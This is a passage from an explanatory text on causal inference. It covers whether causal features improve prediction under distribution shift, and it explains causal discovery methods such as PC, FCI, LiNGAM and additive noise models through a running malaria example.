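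The causal predictors' lower accuracy did not generally come with more stability. The drop in accuracy between old and new domains was often significantly smaller for models that used all the features. Models that used only the causal features had a clearly smaller drop in just one task, predicting death in hospital, but they made the same prediction for every patient, so their stability was useless.

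In all five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the target), adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This was true even though the anti-causal features alone did only about as well in the training domains as always guessing the most common answer, and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks.

Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four related methods on eight of the tasks, and none of these methods ever beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. They also tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

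Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features. To check whether this affected their results, they trained another 468,000 models, removing causal features one at a time, adding others one at a time, and trying 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set in the new domain. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tests improved the results. But that skill is almost certainly a cause of the student's success, so the exceptions don't support causal predictors either.

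### Why using everything won

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the minimax proof, but they conclude that its conditions rarely hold in data like theirs. They also offer a reason why ordinary models do well. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind is the same in both, so a model that has learned those predictions from all the features gains nothing by dropping some of them.

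Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the datasets where causal features had underperformed most. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal were among those whose relationship with the target had changed most between domains. For income, these included place of birth and race. For many of the other features, the relationship had hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, and that Nastl and Hardt's study had not really tested causal predictors.

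They also ran a simulation to show when causal features would win. The data follow the formula

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in the training data. If s is still 1 in the test data, a model that uses everything wins. If s is −1, so that the relationship with r has changed sign, the model that uses only x wins. We can work out where the advantage switches. Suppose the noise has variance 1, b · r has variance V, and x and r are independent and average zero. The full model's error is then 1 + (1 − s)² V, and the causal model's is 1 + s² V. The full model is better whenever s is above one half, so the other features have to lose more than half of their influence before it pays to ignore them. (Read literally, the formula makes r a cause of y too, so the simulation is really about stable and unstable features.)

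This criticism explains the results but does little to support the advice to use causes. Nastl and Hardt had also attributed the results to unmet conditions of the theory, and Machlanski and colleagues examined only three datasets, which they chose for their large gaps. A cause's relationship with the target can also change just because another cause is missing from the data, as with infection and fever. Someone building a model for a new hospital might learn from published research which features are causes, but she couldn't be sure that she had all of them or that their effects would be the same there. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect such variation. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee, but they helped much less in California.

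Hidden causes may also explain why features that are neither causes nor effects are useful. In slides on their work, Reddy and colleagues argue that such features can stand in for an unrecorded variable that differs between domains. For example, the calendar month can stand in for the number of mosquitoes if nobody recorded it. The table gives accuracy in new domains from their comparison, which uses Nastl and Hardt's groups of features.

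| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Leaving out features that are only possible causes hurts performance a lot. Adding the remaining features makes little difference overall and makes the neural network slightly worse. Gradient boosting with only the causal features still does better than IRM with all the features.

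Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, find a similar imbalance even when the domain doesn't change. In theory, the smallest set of features that contains all the information about a target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A model that uses only causes therefore discards information. In 3,450 simulated tasks, restricting a model to the true set often helped. The median reduction in error was 35 per cent for a simple linear method but only 4 per cent for gradient boosting, which already ignores most useless features. When Wan and colleagues estimated the set from data, using it rarely beat using every feature. Leaving out a needed feature causes an error that more data can't remove, whereas the error from including an unnecessary one shrinks as the data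 grow.

Causal knowledge may be more useful for prioritizing variables than for excluding them. In *CAFE*, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a program that builds new features from existing ones, giving priority to likely causes but not using them exclusively. They report that its performance dropped up to four times less under distribution shift than that of a similar program without causal guidance. That figure is the best case from their own tests, and the program has to estimate the causal graph it uses for guidance.

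Nastl and Hardt also mention tasks where causal methods might still be useful, including predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital, the task in the asthma story. Sending patients home is an intervention that could well reverse a correlation, as happened in Machlanski and colleagues' simulation.

### When a few cases from the new setting are available

The models discussed so far had no labelled data from the new domain. In practice, a hospital can often test at least a few of its own patients first. Kostin and colleagues studied how much causal knowledge adds in that situation.

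In one example, genetic predisposition and sun exposure cause skin cancer, which in turn causes two symptoms. Patients in the new setting have a different range of skin tones, which changes how one symptom looks. The other symptom has the same relationship with the disease as before, although nobody knows this in advance. A model that uses only the causes is safe, but one that also uses the unchanged symptom is equally safe and more accurate.

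In their numerical version, all the noise has variance 1. Both causes and the unreliable symptom shift by an amount t, so t = 1 means a shift of one standard deviation of the noise. The average squared errors in the new domain are:

| Features | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
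| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model that uses everything is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the model that uses only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. The causes-only model is not the best at any value of t.

A few labelled patients from the new domain can help to choose between these models. The number needed depends on the *margin* Δ, the difference between two models' errors in the new domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that about 1/Δ labelled cases are enough to pick the better of two models, apart from constant factors and a minimum number that grows with the number of features, and that no method can do so reliably with far fewer than 1/Δ. Picking the model with the smaller error on the new cases can require about 1/Δ² cases, so for a margin of 0.1 it could take roughly a hundred cases instead of ten.

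The procedure first uses the plentiful old data to train one candidate model for each set of features that might be stable. It discards candidates whose predictions differ too much from those of a model trained only on the new cases. It then combines the remaining candidates, discards any that are far from the combination, and repeats this until nothing changes. If every candidate is bad, it uses the model trained on the new cases.

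Large shifts make the choice easier because unstable models then fail by a wide margin. When the shift is small, a causal model and an ordinary one may perform too similarly to tell apart, but then choosing the wrong one does little harm. In simulations of the skin cancer example, four new cases were too few to rule out the bad candidates at medium shifts, and eight worked noticeably better. The proofs cover linear models with a lot of data from the old domain. In a test on gene activity, a system with many unmeasured influences, invariant causal prediction did not accept any set of features, so Kostin and colleagues had to start from all 512 possible sets.

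### A malaria model that ignores fever

The table uses the invented exposure figures to compare malaria models trained in the rainy season. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of infection and the patient's true status, which is 1 if infected and 0 if not. In the last column, the clinic has suppressed every patient's fever before the nurse takes a temperature.

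| Features | Rainy season | Dry season | Rainy season, no fevers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.263 |
| Exposure | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.207 |
| Exposure and fever | 0.194 | 0.115 | 0.218 |
| None (49% for everyone) | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Including exposure in the model solves most of the dry-season problem, because exposure accounts for the fall in infections. Adding fever to that model then helps in the rainy season and does almost no harm in the dry season. If every fever is suppressed, the combined model does only slightly worse than the causal one. Fever here is either present or absent, so no intervention can push it to the extreme values that the minimax result guards against.

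The results for exposure depend on measuring it well. Real clinics don't know how many infectious mosquitoes have bitten a patient. They might know whether she sleeps under a bed net, which affects her risk but is a poor guide to how many mosquitoes there are that month. A model restricted to such weak causes would be close to the last row of the table, predicting the rainy-season average for almost everyone. In the dry season it would do about as badly as a model that used only fever, even though all its features were real causes.

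A clinic that had blood tests for a few dozen patients at the start of the dry season could check its models directly. Applying Kostin and colleagues' rule loosely, it would need about eight patients to tell that the exposure model was better than the fever model, because their errors differ by 0.128. It would need more than a thousand patients to decide whether to add fever to the exposure model, because adding it changes the dry-season error by less than 0.001.

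## Inferring causal structure from patterns of independence

Predicting from causes, or choosing which variables to adjust for, requires a causal graph. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to infer that graph from data. Data on malaria and fever alone fit an arrow in either direction. Adding data on a third variable can sometimes settle the direction, even without an intervention.

### How influenza can give the direction

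Suppose researchers visit 1,000 villagers at home and record who has malaria, influenza and fever. They find that 300 people have malaria, 200 have influenza and 60 have both, so having one illness doesn't make the other more or less likely. Fever affects 10 per cent of people with neither illness, 50 per cent of those with malaria alone, 80 per cent of those with influenza alone and 90 per cent of those with both.

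| Group | Malaria, among people with influenza | Malaria, among people without influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| People with fever | 54 of 166 (33%) | 120 of 176 (68%) |

Malaria and influenza are independent in the village as a whole but strongly associated among villagers with a fever. A feverish villager without influenza has a fever for some other reason, most likely malaria. If she has influenza, that may already explain her fever.

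Now imagine an analyst who has these counts but knows nothing about medicine. Fever is associated with both illnesses, and the illnesses are not associated with each other. If that means there is an arrow between fever and each illness but none between the illnesses, four graphs remain (I stands for influenza):

| Graph | Malaria and influenza, among everyone | Malaria and influenza, among people with the same fever status |
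|---|---|---|
| M → F → I | Associated | Independent |
| M ← F ← I | Associated | Independent |
| M ← F → I | Associated | Independent |
| M → F ← I | Independent | Associated |

Only the last graph, in which fever is a collider, fits the survey, where influenza affects 20 per cent of people with malaria and 20 per cent of people without it. If one of the other graphs were true and fever were as common with each illness as in the survey, those figures would be 30 and 16 per cent.

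Most three-variable patterns are less informative. In the chain rainfall → mosquitoes → malaria, rainfall and malaria are associated, but they are independent among places with the same number of mosquitoes. The reversed chain, in which malaria causes mosquitoes and mosquitoes cause rain, implies the same associations and independences.

### Reading independences off a graph

For larger graphs, a rule called *d-separation* shows which variables must be independent. Take two variables, X and Y, and a set S of other variables to hold fixed, which means comparing only cases with the same values of S. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects X and Y, whichever way the arrows point. S blocks a path if at least one of these is true:

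- A variable on the path that is not a collider belongs to S.
- The path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects belongs to S.

A set of variables S d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. With nothing held fixed, the collider at fever blocks the path between malaria and influenza. Holding fever fixed opens the path, and so does holding fixed an effect of fever, such as going to a clinic.

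Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences, and all the graphs equivalent to one another form a Markov equivalence class. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) give a simple test for equivalence in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, in either direction, and the same *unshielded* colliders. A collider X → Y ← Z is unshielded if no arrow joins X and Z. Three variables can form 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 classes. The largest class contains the six graphs in which all three pairs are linked, and these imply no independences.

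Inferring a graph from independences requires three assumptions. The *causal Markov assumption* is that variables d-separated in the true graph are independent in the data. *Faithfulness* is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from d-separation and not from effects that happen to cancel. *Causal sufficiency* means that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. These assumptions don't come from the data, so using them to infer causal direction from passive records doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem.

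### The PC algorithm

The best-known method of this type is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of its inventors, the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose the village survey also recorded exposure to infectious mosquitoes and visits to a clinic, and that the true graph is

exposure → malaria → fever ← influenza, with fever → clinic visit.

PC starts by linking every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which makes ten edges here. It then tests whether each pair is independent with nothing held fixed, then with one variable held fixed, then two, and so on, using only variables that still have an edge to one of the pair. As soon as it finds an independence, it deletes the edge and records what it was holding fixed. With perfect tests it deletes six edges:

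| Deleted edge | Held fixed |
|---|---|
| Exposure – influenza | Nothing |
| Malaria – influenza | Nothing |
| Exposure – fever | Malaria |
| Exposure – clinic visit | Malaria |
| Malaria – clinic visit | Fever |
| Influenza – clinic visit | Fever |

This takes about 27 of the 80 possible tests, depending on their order. The remaining edges connect exposure to malaria, and connect fever to malaria, influenza and clinic visits.

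PC next looks for colliders by examining each pair of variables that share a neighbour but have no edge between them. If the neighbour wasn't among the variables held fixed to make the pair independent, it must be a collider. Malaria and influenza are independent with nothing held fixed, so PC draws malaria → fever ← influenza. Malaria and clinic visits are independent only when fever is held fixed, so fever is not a collider between those two.

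Finally, PC fills in any directions that now follow. An arrow from clinic visits to fever would create the collider that PC has ruled out, so the arrow must run from fever to clinic visits. Similar rules prevent loops. The edge between exposure and malaria stays undirected, because both directions imply the same independences. If the survey had also recorded an inherited resistance to infection that is independent of exposure, malaria would have been a collider between the two, and PC could have drawn an arrow from exposure to malaria.

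### Searching by score

Instead of testing independences one by one, a program can give each graph a score for how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. A common choice is

score = log-likelihood − (k/2) × ln n

where the log-likelihood measures the fit, k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and n is the number of records. In the village survey, an arrow from influenza to fever raises the log-likelihood by about 130 and costs 3.5, so it is worth adding. An arrow from influenza to malaria costs the same and improves nothing.

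Greedy equivalence search (GES), which the computer scientist David Chickering published in 2002, starts with a graph that has no arrows. It repeatedly adds the arrow that improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes arrows in the same way. At each step it compares equivalence classes, since equivalent graphs get the same score. With unlimited data, GES finds the right class if the same assumptions hold.

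Both approaches need much more computation as variables are added. The number of possible independence tests for n variables is n(n − 1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻², which is about 50 million for 20 variables. PC needs far fewer if each variable has only a few neighbours. Score-based search chooses among graphs without loops, and the number of these grows from 29,281 for five variables to more than four billion billion for ten. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by learning a small graph around each variable and combining the results by a weighted vote.

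### Hidden causes and selected samples

Causal sufficiency is hard to believe in most studies. In a real village, malaria and influenza might both depend on the season. If the survey recorded the season, PC could hold it fixed, find the illnesses independent and still identify fever as a collider. If the survey did not record it, the illnesses would stay associated whatever PC held fixed. PC would then keep the edges between all three pairs among malaria, influenza and fever, and would no longer identify fever as a collider.

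The fast causal inference (FCI) method allows for hidden causes and for samples that over-represent some groups. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from genetics that shows why both matter. When researchers grow cells over many generations, fast-growing cells take over. If genes A and B both affect growth, this selection makes their activity associated. If an unmeasured regulator also acts on genes B and C, all three genes are associated, and someone could wrongly conclude that A influences B and C.

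Each edge in FCI's output has a mark at both ends. For an edge between X and Y, the mark at X's end means the following:

| Mark at X | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tail (–) | X causes Y, directly or indirectly, or affects who gets into the sample |
| Arrowhead (>) | X does neither |
| Circle (o) | The independences don't settle it |

An edge with two arrowheads, X ↔ Y, therefore means that neither variable causes the other and a hidden cause links them. An edge with two tails indicates selection.

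Given perfect tests on the village survey, FCI would produce

exposure o–o malaria o→ fever ←o influenza, with fever → clinic visit.

This answer is less definite than PC's. The arrowhead at fever means the influenza data rule out fever causing malaria, but the circle at malaria means they don't settle whether malaria causes fever, as in the true model, or a hidden variable causes both. The arrow from fever to clinic visits is definite. If a hidden variable linked those two, malaria and clinic visits would be associated through it when fever is held fixed, and the tests found no such association.

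Recording inherited resistance would help here too. The data would then include two unrelated causes of malaria, so the same reasoning would establish that the arrow runs from malaria to fever.

### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness can fail when a cause acts through several routes. In an example from Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y is a measure of later disease, and Z stands for all their unmeasured common causes. On standardised scales,

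X = 0.9 Z + noise
Y = 0.72 X − 0.8 Z + noise

The correlation between X and Y is 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8), which is zero. Smoking has a large effect on disease in this model, but a researcher using a method that assumes faithfulness would find no correlation and conclude that smoking has no effect.

Cancellation can also reverse arrows. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-variable case, which could look like this for malaria. Rain increases the number of mosquitoes, which increases malaria. People hang up more bed nets when it rains and when mosquitoes bite, and the nets reduce malaria.

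| Route from rain to malaria | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rain → mosquitoes → malaria | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Rain → nets → malaria | 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 |
| Rain → mosquitoes → nets → malaria | 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.1 |

The effects add up to zero, so rain and malaria are independent with nothing held fixed. PC deletes the edge between them, which is correct, since rain has no direct effect on malaria. Without the cancellation, however, PC would have found them independent only with mosquitoes and nets held fixed. Because it found them independent with nothing held fixed, it treats mosquitoes and nets as colliders, and its output wrongly shows malaria causing both. More data would not help, because every test result was correct.

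The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. If the strengths of the effects were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. Robins and colleagues add that many researchers already rely on something similar when they drop variables with small regression coefficients from a study of causes.

The coincidence argument is weakest for systems that were designed or evolved to keep something constant. A health ministry that sent nets wherever infections were rising could produce this kind of cancellation. Faithfulness also fails, without any coincidence, when one variable determines another. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, mention company accounts, where some items are sums of others. Similarly, if a survey records both a person's temperature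 and whether it is at least 37.5 °C, fever is independent of everything else once temperature is fixed.

Part of faithfulness can be tested. In the rain example, rain and malaria are independent with nothing held fixed and again with mosquitoes and nets held fixed. The first result implies that mosquitoes are a collider and the second implies that they are not, so some effects must have cancelled out. A version of the PC algorithm called conservative PC searches for such contradictions and marks the affected arrow directions as ambiguous. It still assumes adjacency-faithfulness, which means that two variables with an arrow between them are never independent, whatever is held fixed. Jahn and colleagues point out that no method could do better in their example, because a graph with the wrong arrows and a different cancellation would produce the same data.

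### Effects that nearly cancel

With a finite sample, a very weak association looks the same as none. The coincidence argument doesn't rule out such weak associations, because near-cancellations are common. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) generated random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, and gave each arrow a random strength between −1 and 1. They looked for pairs of variables that should be associated according to the graph but were almost uncorrelated, either overall or with other variables held fixed.

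| Correlation weaker than | Share of graphs with at least one such pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 70% |

Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes tens of thousands of records, and one of 0.001 takes millions. Considering only the correlations that matter most for the PC algorithm lowered the shares only slightly. Results were worse for larger and denser graphs.

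Some of these weak correlations come from weak arrows, and missing those arrows may do little harm. When Uhler and colleagues allowed only strong arrows, the problem shrank a lot in graphs with a single route between any two variables, but hardly changed in graphs with many routes, because strong effects can also cancel each other out.

The exact percentages depend on drawing the strengths evenly between −1 and 1, and nobody knows how strong causal effects typically are in nature. A single near-cancellation might also affect only a small part of a graph. Even so, the results show that near-cancellations are too common for a researcher with a few thousand records to ignore.

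### Why no sample size is always enough

In the smoking example, suppose the effect of Z on disease is −0.799 instead of −0.8. The effects no longer cancel exactly, so faithfulness holds, but the correlation is only 0.0009, and detecting it would take about ten million people. With a study of 10,000, researchers would almost certainly find nothing and conclude that smoking is harmless.

Someone who did study ten million people could face a model with an effect of −0.79999, and a similar model exists for any sample size. Robins and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when there may be hidden common causes. For each faithful model there is a sample size that makes errors rare, a property called *pointwise consistency*. *Uniform consistency* would require one sample size that works for every faithful model, and no method can have it, whether it uses classical tests, Bayesian tests or scores.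 Spirtes and Zhang report that the problem remains without hidden causes if the time order of the variables is unknown.

The difficulty disappears when the order of the variables is known and none are hidden. Uhler and colleagues note that one can then test each possible arrow directly while holding the earlier variables fixed, which is an ordinary statistical problem. A researcher who knows that mosquito bites come before infection, and infection before fever, should therefore use that order rather than have an algorithm infer it.

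Otherwise, a uniform guarantee requires a stronger assumption than faithfulness. *Strong faithfulness* rules out near-cancellations as well as exact ones, but Uhler and colleagues found that it often fails. Spirtes and Zhang propose a weaker assumption, called k-triangle-faithfulness. It allows weak effects to leave weak correlations, and requires only that a strong effect doesn't almost vanish when three variables are all directly linked. In exchange, their method sometimes gives no answer. They also say it isn't clear that their assumption is much more likely to be true. *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (2013) instead proposes searching for the ordering of the variables that needs the fewest arrows. This method also has a uniform guarantee under a condition weaker than strong faithfulness.

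### Unreliable tests and their consequences

All these methods also need a way to judge independence from limited data. If the variables held fixed have only a few values, one can group the cases by those values and compare cases within each group. But ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 groups, and the 2,986 complete rainy-season records from Burkina Faso would average about three patients per group.

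Continuous variables make this harder, because an exact value almost never occurs twice. A test has to compare cases with similar values and assume that little changes between them. The statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, any test that raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time also detects each real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Assuming that relationships are linear or smooth avoids this problem, but the resulting graph may be wrong if the assumption is false.

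PC needs many tests, and it treats a failure to find an association as proof that there is none. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that a single search can involve hundreds or thousands of tests, usually without correction for their number, and identifies the tests' limited ability to detect real dependences as a central bottleneck.

One mistake can also cause others. Suppose a small village survey misses the association between malaria and fever. PC deletes that edge, so fever is no longer a collider, and the output has no arrows at all. Or suppose malaria and influenza look associated by chance, which happens in about one survey in twenty at the usual 5 per cent threshold. PC may then keep an edge between them. Exposure and influenza are still independent with nothing held fixed, so malaria now looks like a collider between them,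 and PC's output wrongly shows influenza as a cause of malaria. The same mistake produces an arrow from exposure to malaria, which is correct but unjustified.

### Limiting false claims

Jahn and colleagues try only to limit the false claims in the output, a more modest goal than recovering the whole graph. They argue that a false causal claim often does more damage than a missed one. Their measure is the *false discovery rate*, the share of edges that someone would have to delete before the graph implied no false associations. It counts arrows that point the wrong way as well as edges that shouldn't exist, but it doesn't penalise omissions.

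Their method, m-conservative PC, first builds a network linking pairs of variables that are associated when all the others are held fixed. It then tests each pair for independence while holding fixed various sets of nearby variables in the network, with m setting how far from the pair those variables can be. Unlike ordinary PC, it doesn't stop at the first independence it finds, and it corrects for the number of pairs. It marks a direction as ambiguous if the results conflict.

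They prove that the average false discovery rate is at most

(Δ + 1) × α + p

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any variable in the true graph, α is the significance level and p is the chance that the first step misses an association. In the village graph, fever has three neighbours, so with α = 0.01 and p = 0.01 the limit would be 5 per cent.

The proof covers linear relationships with normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes. It still requires a very weak form of faithfulness, which becomes weaker as m grows and finally disappears. A large m takes more computing time, because it means running every possible test. In simulations with built-in cancellations, including the one behind the rain example, the method produced almost no false claims, while PC, conservative PC and GES all produced them.

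The guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result because a method can avoid false claims by making few claims. In the smoking example, leaving out the arrow from smoking to disease would not count as a false discovery. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that their output often leaves many directions ambiguous, and they recommend using it to choose the next experiments. Intervening on the middle variable of an ambiguous triple would settle its directions.

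### If all the data come from a clinic

In the malaria and influenza example, the independence of the two illnesses depended on visiting people at home. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the feverish villagers and 10 per cent of the others go to a clinic, and an analyst has only the clinic's records. Among the patients, about 32 per cent of those with influenza have malaria, compared with 53 per cent of those without influenza. The two illnesses are no longer independent, because selecting on clinic visits partly opens the path between them.

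Given the clinic's records of malaria, influenza and fever, PC would find no independences, so it would keep an edge between every pair and draw no arrows. This result is misleading, because it includes a direct link between malaria and influenza that does not exist. All six graphs consistent with it contain this link, so the true graph is not among them.

FCI would keep the same three edges but put a circle at every end. This is correct, since the circles allow for the possibility that selection produced the link, but they leave open whether malaria causes fever. The patients in the Burkina Faso study had all come to a clinic too, so even if they had all been tested for influenza as well, their records might not have shown the pattern that reveals the direction.

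## Telling cause from effect by the shape of the relationship

Methods based on independence need at least three variables, because with only two there is nothing to hold fixed. But if both variables vary over a fine scale, we can sometimes tell which one is the cause from the shape of their relationship. This requires an assumption about how causes produce effects, such as that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

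### Straight lines

Suppose a patient's parasite load X, on a scale from 0 to 2, raises her temperature by X degrees, and that unrelated influences add up to 2 degrees more:

temperature = 36 + X + noise

Suppose also that the load and the noise are independent and uniform, so that every value from 0 to 2 is equally likely. An analyst who doesn't know the causal direction can fit a straight line each way. Predicting temperature from load gives 37 + X, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 degree at every load. Predicting load from temperature gives (temperature − 36) / 2, and those errors behave differently:

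| Temperature | Predicted load | Possible true loads | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 °C | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 38 °C | 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 39 °C | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 40 °C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A patient can have a temperature of exactly 36 °C only if her load and the noise are both zero, so her load can be predicted perfectly from that temperature. At 38 °C, any load is possible. The errors, or *residuals*, therefore depend on the predictor when load is predicted from temperature, but not when temperature is predicted from load, which is the true causal direction. They are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions, so the analyst needs a test that can detect other kinds of dependence.

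If the load and the noise were normal instead, with the same variances, the errors in predicting load would have a standard deviation of 0.41 at every temperature, and both directions would fit perfectly. A plot of noise against load shows why. Uniform values fill a square, while normal values form a round cloud. Reversing the regression amounts to turning the plot by 45 degrees, which changes the square but not the cloud. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) give the general formula in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. If Y = aX + noise, and X and the noise are normal, then X = bY + noise fits equally well, with b = a·var(X) / (a²·var(X) + var(noise)).

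*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) extended the idea to any number of variables. Its model, LiNGAM, assumes straight-line effects, no loops, no hidden common causes, and independent noise terms that are not normally distributed. Under these assumptions, unlimited data would determine the whole graph and the strength of every arrow, whereas independence tests usually narrow the graph only to a Markov equivalence class.

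The method finds the graph using independent component analysis, which can also separate recordings of several people talking into individual voices. The noise terms correspond to the voices, and the measured variables correspond to the recordings. In the example, temperature contains two independent components and load contains only one of them, so load must come first.

LiNGAM doesn't require faithfulness, so it could still recover the arrows in the earlier example where bed nets exactly cancelled the effect of rain on malaria, as long as the noise wasn't normal. Shimizu and colleagues add that passive data can sometimes show that the assumptions are false but can never fully confirm them.

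### Curved relationships

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, replaced the straight line with an arbitrary function:

Y = f(X) + noise, with the noise independent of X

In this *additive noise model*, a curved relationship can reveal the direction of causation even if the noise is normal. Suppose temperature rises by 2 degrees per unit of load in light infections but by only half a degree in heavy ones, with noise of about 0.2 degrees in both. An analyst working backwards from temperature can estimate a light load to within about 0.1 units but a heavy one only to within about 0.4. The size of the errors then depends on the temperature, so the reverse model doesn't fit.

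Hoyer and colleagues proved that a backward model is almost never possible. They assumed that the function and the noise distribution are smooth, and that no value of X or of the noise is impossible. For a given function and noise distribution, apart from degenerate cases, the distributions of X that also allow a backward model can be described with at most three numbers, while describing every possible distribution would take infinitely many. If X and the noise are both normally distributed, a backward model exists only when the function is a straight line.

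Another exception is Y = −X + noise, where both X and the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve often used for extremes such as annual floods. In this case, a curved backward model fits perfectly. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2008), in *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models*, studied a more general model, Y = g(f(X) + noise), where g could represent distortion by a measuring instrument. According to Mooij and colleagues, they also showed that every additive model that can be reversed belongs to one of five classes.

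The procedure that Hoyer and colleagues proposed for real data has four steps:

1. Test whether X and Y are independent. If they are, stop.
2. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and test whether the residuals are independent of X.
3. Do the same with X and Y exchanged.
4. If only one direction passes, accept it. If both pass, the data don't settle the direction. If neither does, the process is more complicated than the model.

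They tried it on three pairs of variables whose causal direction was known. Each p-value below is the probability of seeing at least as much dependence by chance if the residuals were independent of the predictor.

| Cause → effect | p-value, true direction | p-value, reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an Old Faithful geyser eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 0.000000004 |
| Age of an abalone (a shellfish) → length of its shell | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
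| Altitude of a German weather station → average temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test rejects both directions for the weather data. Hoyer and colleagues favoured altitude as the cause because the reverse model fitted much worse. Mooij and colleagues later turned this comparison into a rule that chooses the direction whose residuals depend less on the presumed cause. They proved that, with enough data, one form of this rule finds the right direction if exactly one direction fits an additive noise model. But the rule gives an answer even when neither direction fits.

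### Independence of cause and mechanism

Data can still fit an additive noise model in the wrong direction, but only if the distribution of the true cause happens to match its mechanism in a special way. Mooij and colleagues therefore regard the method as resting on an empirical assumption. The wider principle is that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues used this principle to reason about prediction.

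This principle can reveal which variable is the cause even when the data contain no noise. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X². Half of the X values are below 0.5, so half of the Y values are below 0.25. Y values are most concentrated near 0, where the curve is flattest. If Y were the cause, its values would be most common exactly where X rises most steeply with Y, which would be a strange coincidence. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), a family of methods based on this reasoning, takes the more evenly spread variable to be the cause.

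A more general version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, give the resulting inequality for the case where X causes Y:

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)), up to a constant

Describing the cause and then the mechanism should take no more bits than describing the effect and then the reverse relationship. No program can compute the length of the shortest description, K, in every case, so practical methods estimate it by fitting models and counting the bits needed to describe the data.

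The principle is plausible when separate processes determine the cause and the mechanism. For example, people choose where to build weather stations, and physics makes mountain air colder. Building more stations in the Alps would change the distribution of station altitudes but not how altitude affects temperature.

IGCI's assumption that the cause's distribution is unrelated to the function linking cause to effect is less plausible when evolution, engineering or human choice has adapted one to the other. In 1981, the biologist Simon Laughlin reported that certain cells in the fly's eye respond most steeply to the levels of contrast that are most common in natural scenes. A cell perfectly adapted in this way would use every response level equally often, so its responses would be more evenly spread than the contrasts. IGCI would therefore wrongly identify the cell's response as the cause of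 the contrast in the scene. Doctors may create a similar match when they choose drug doses based on how patients respond.

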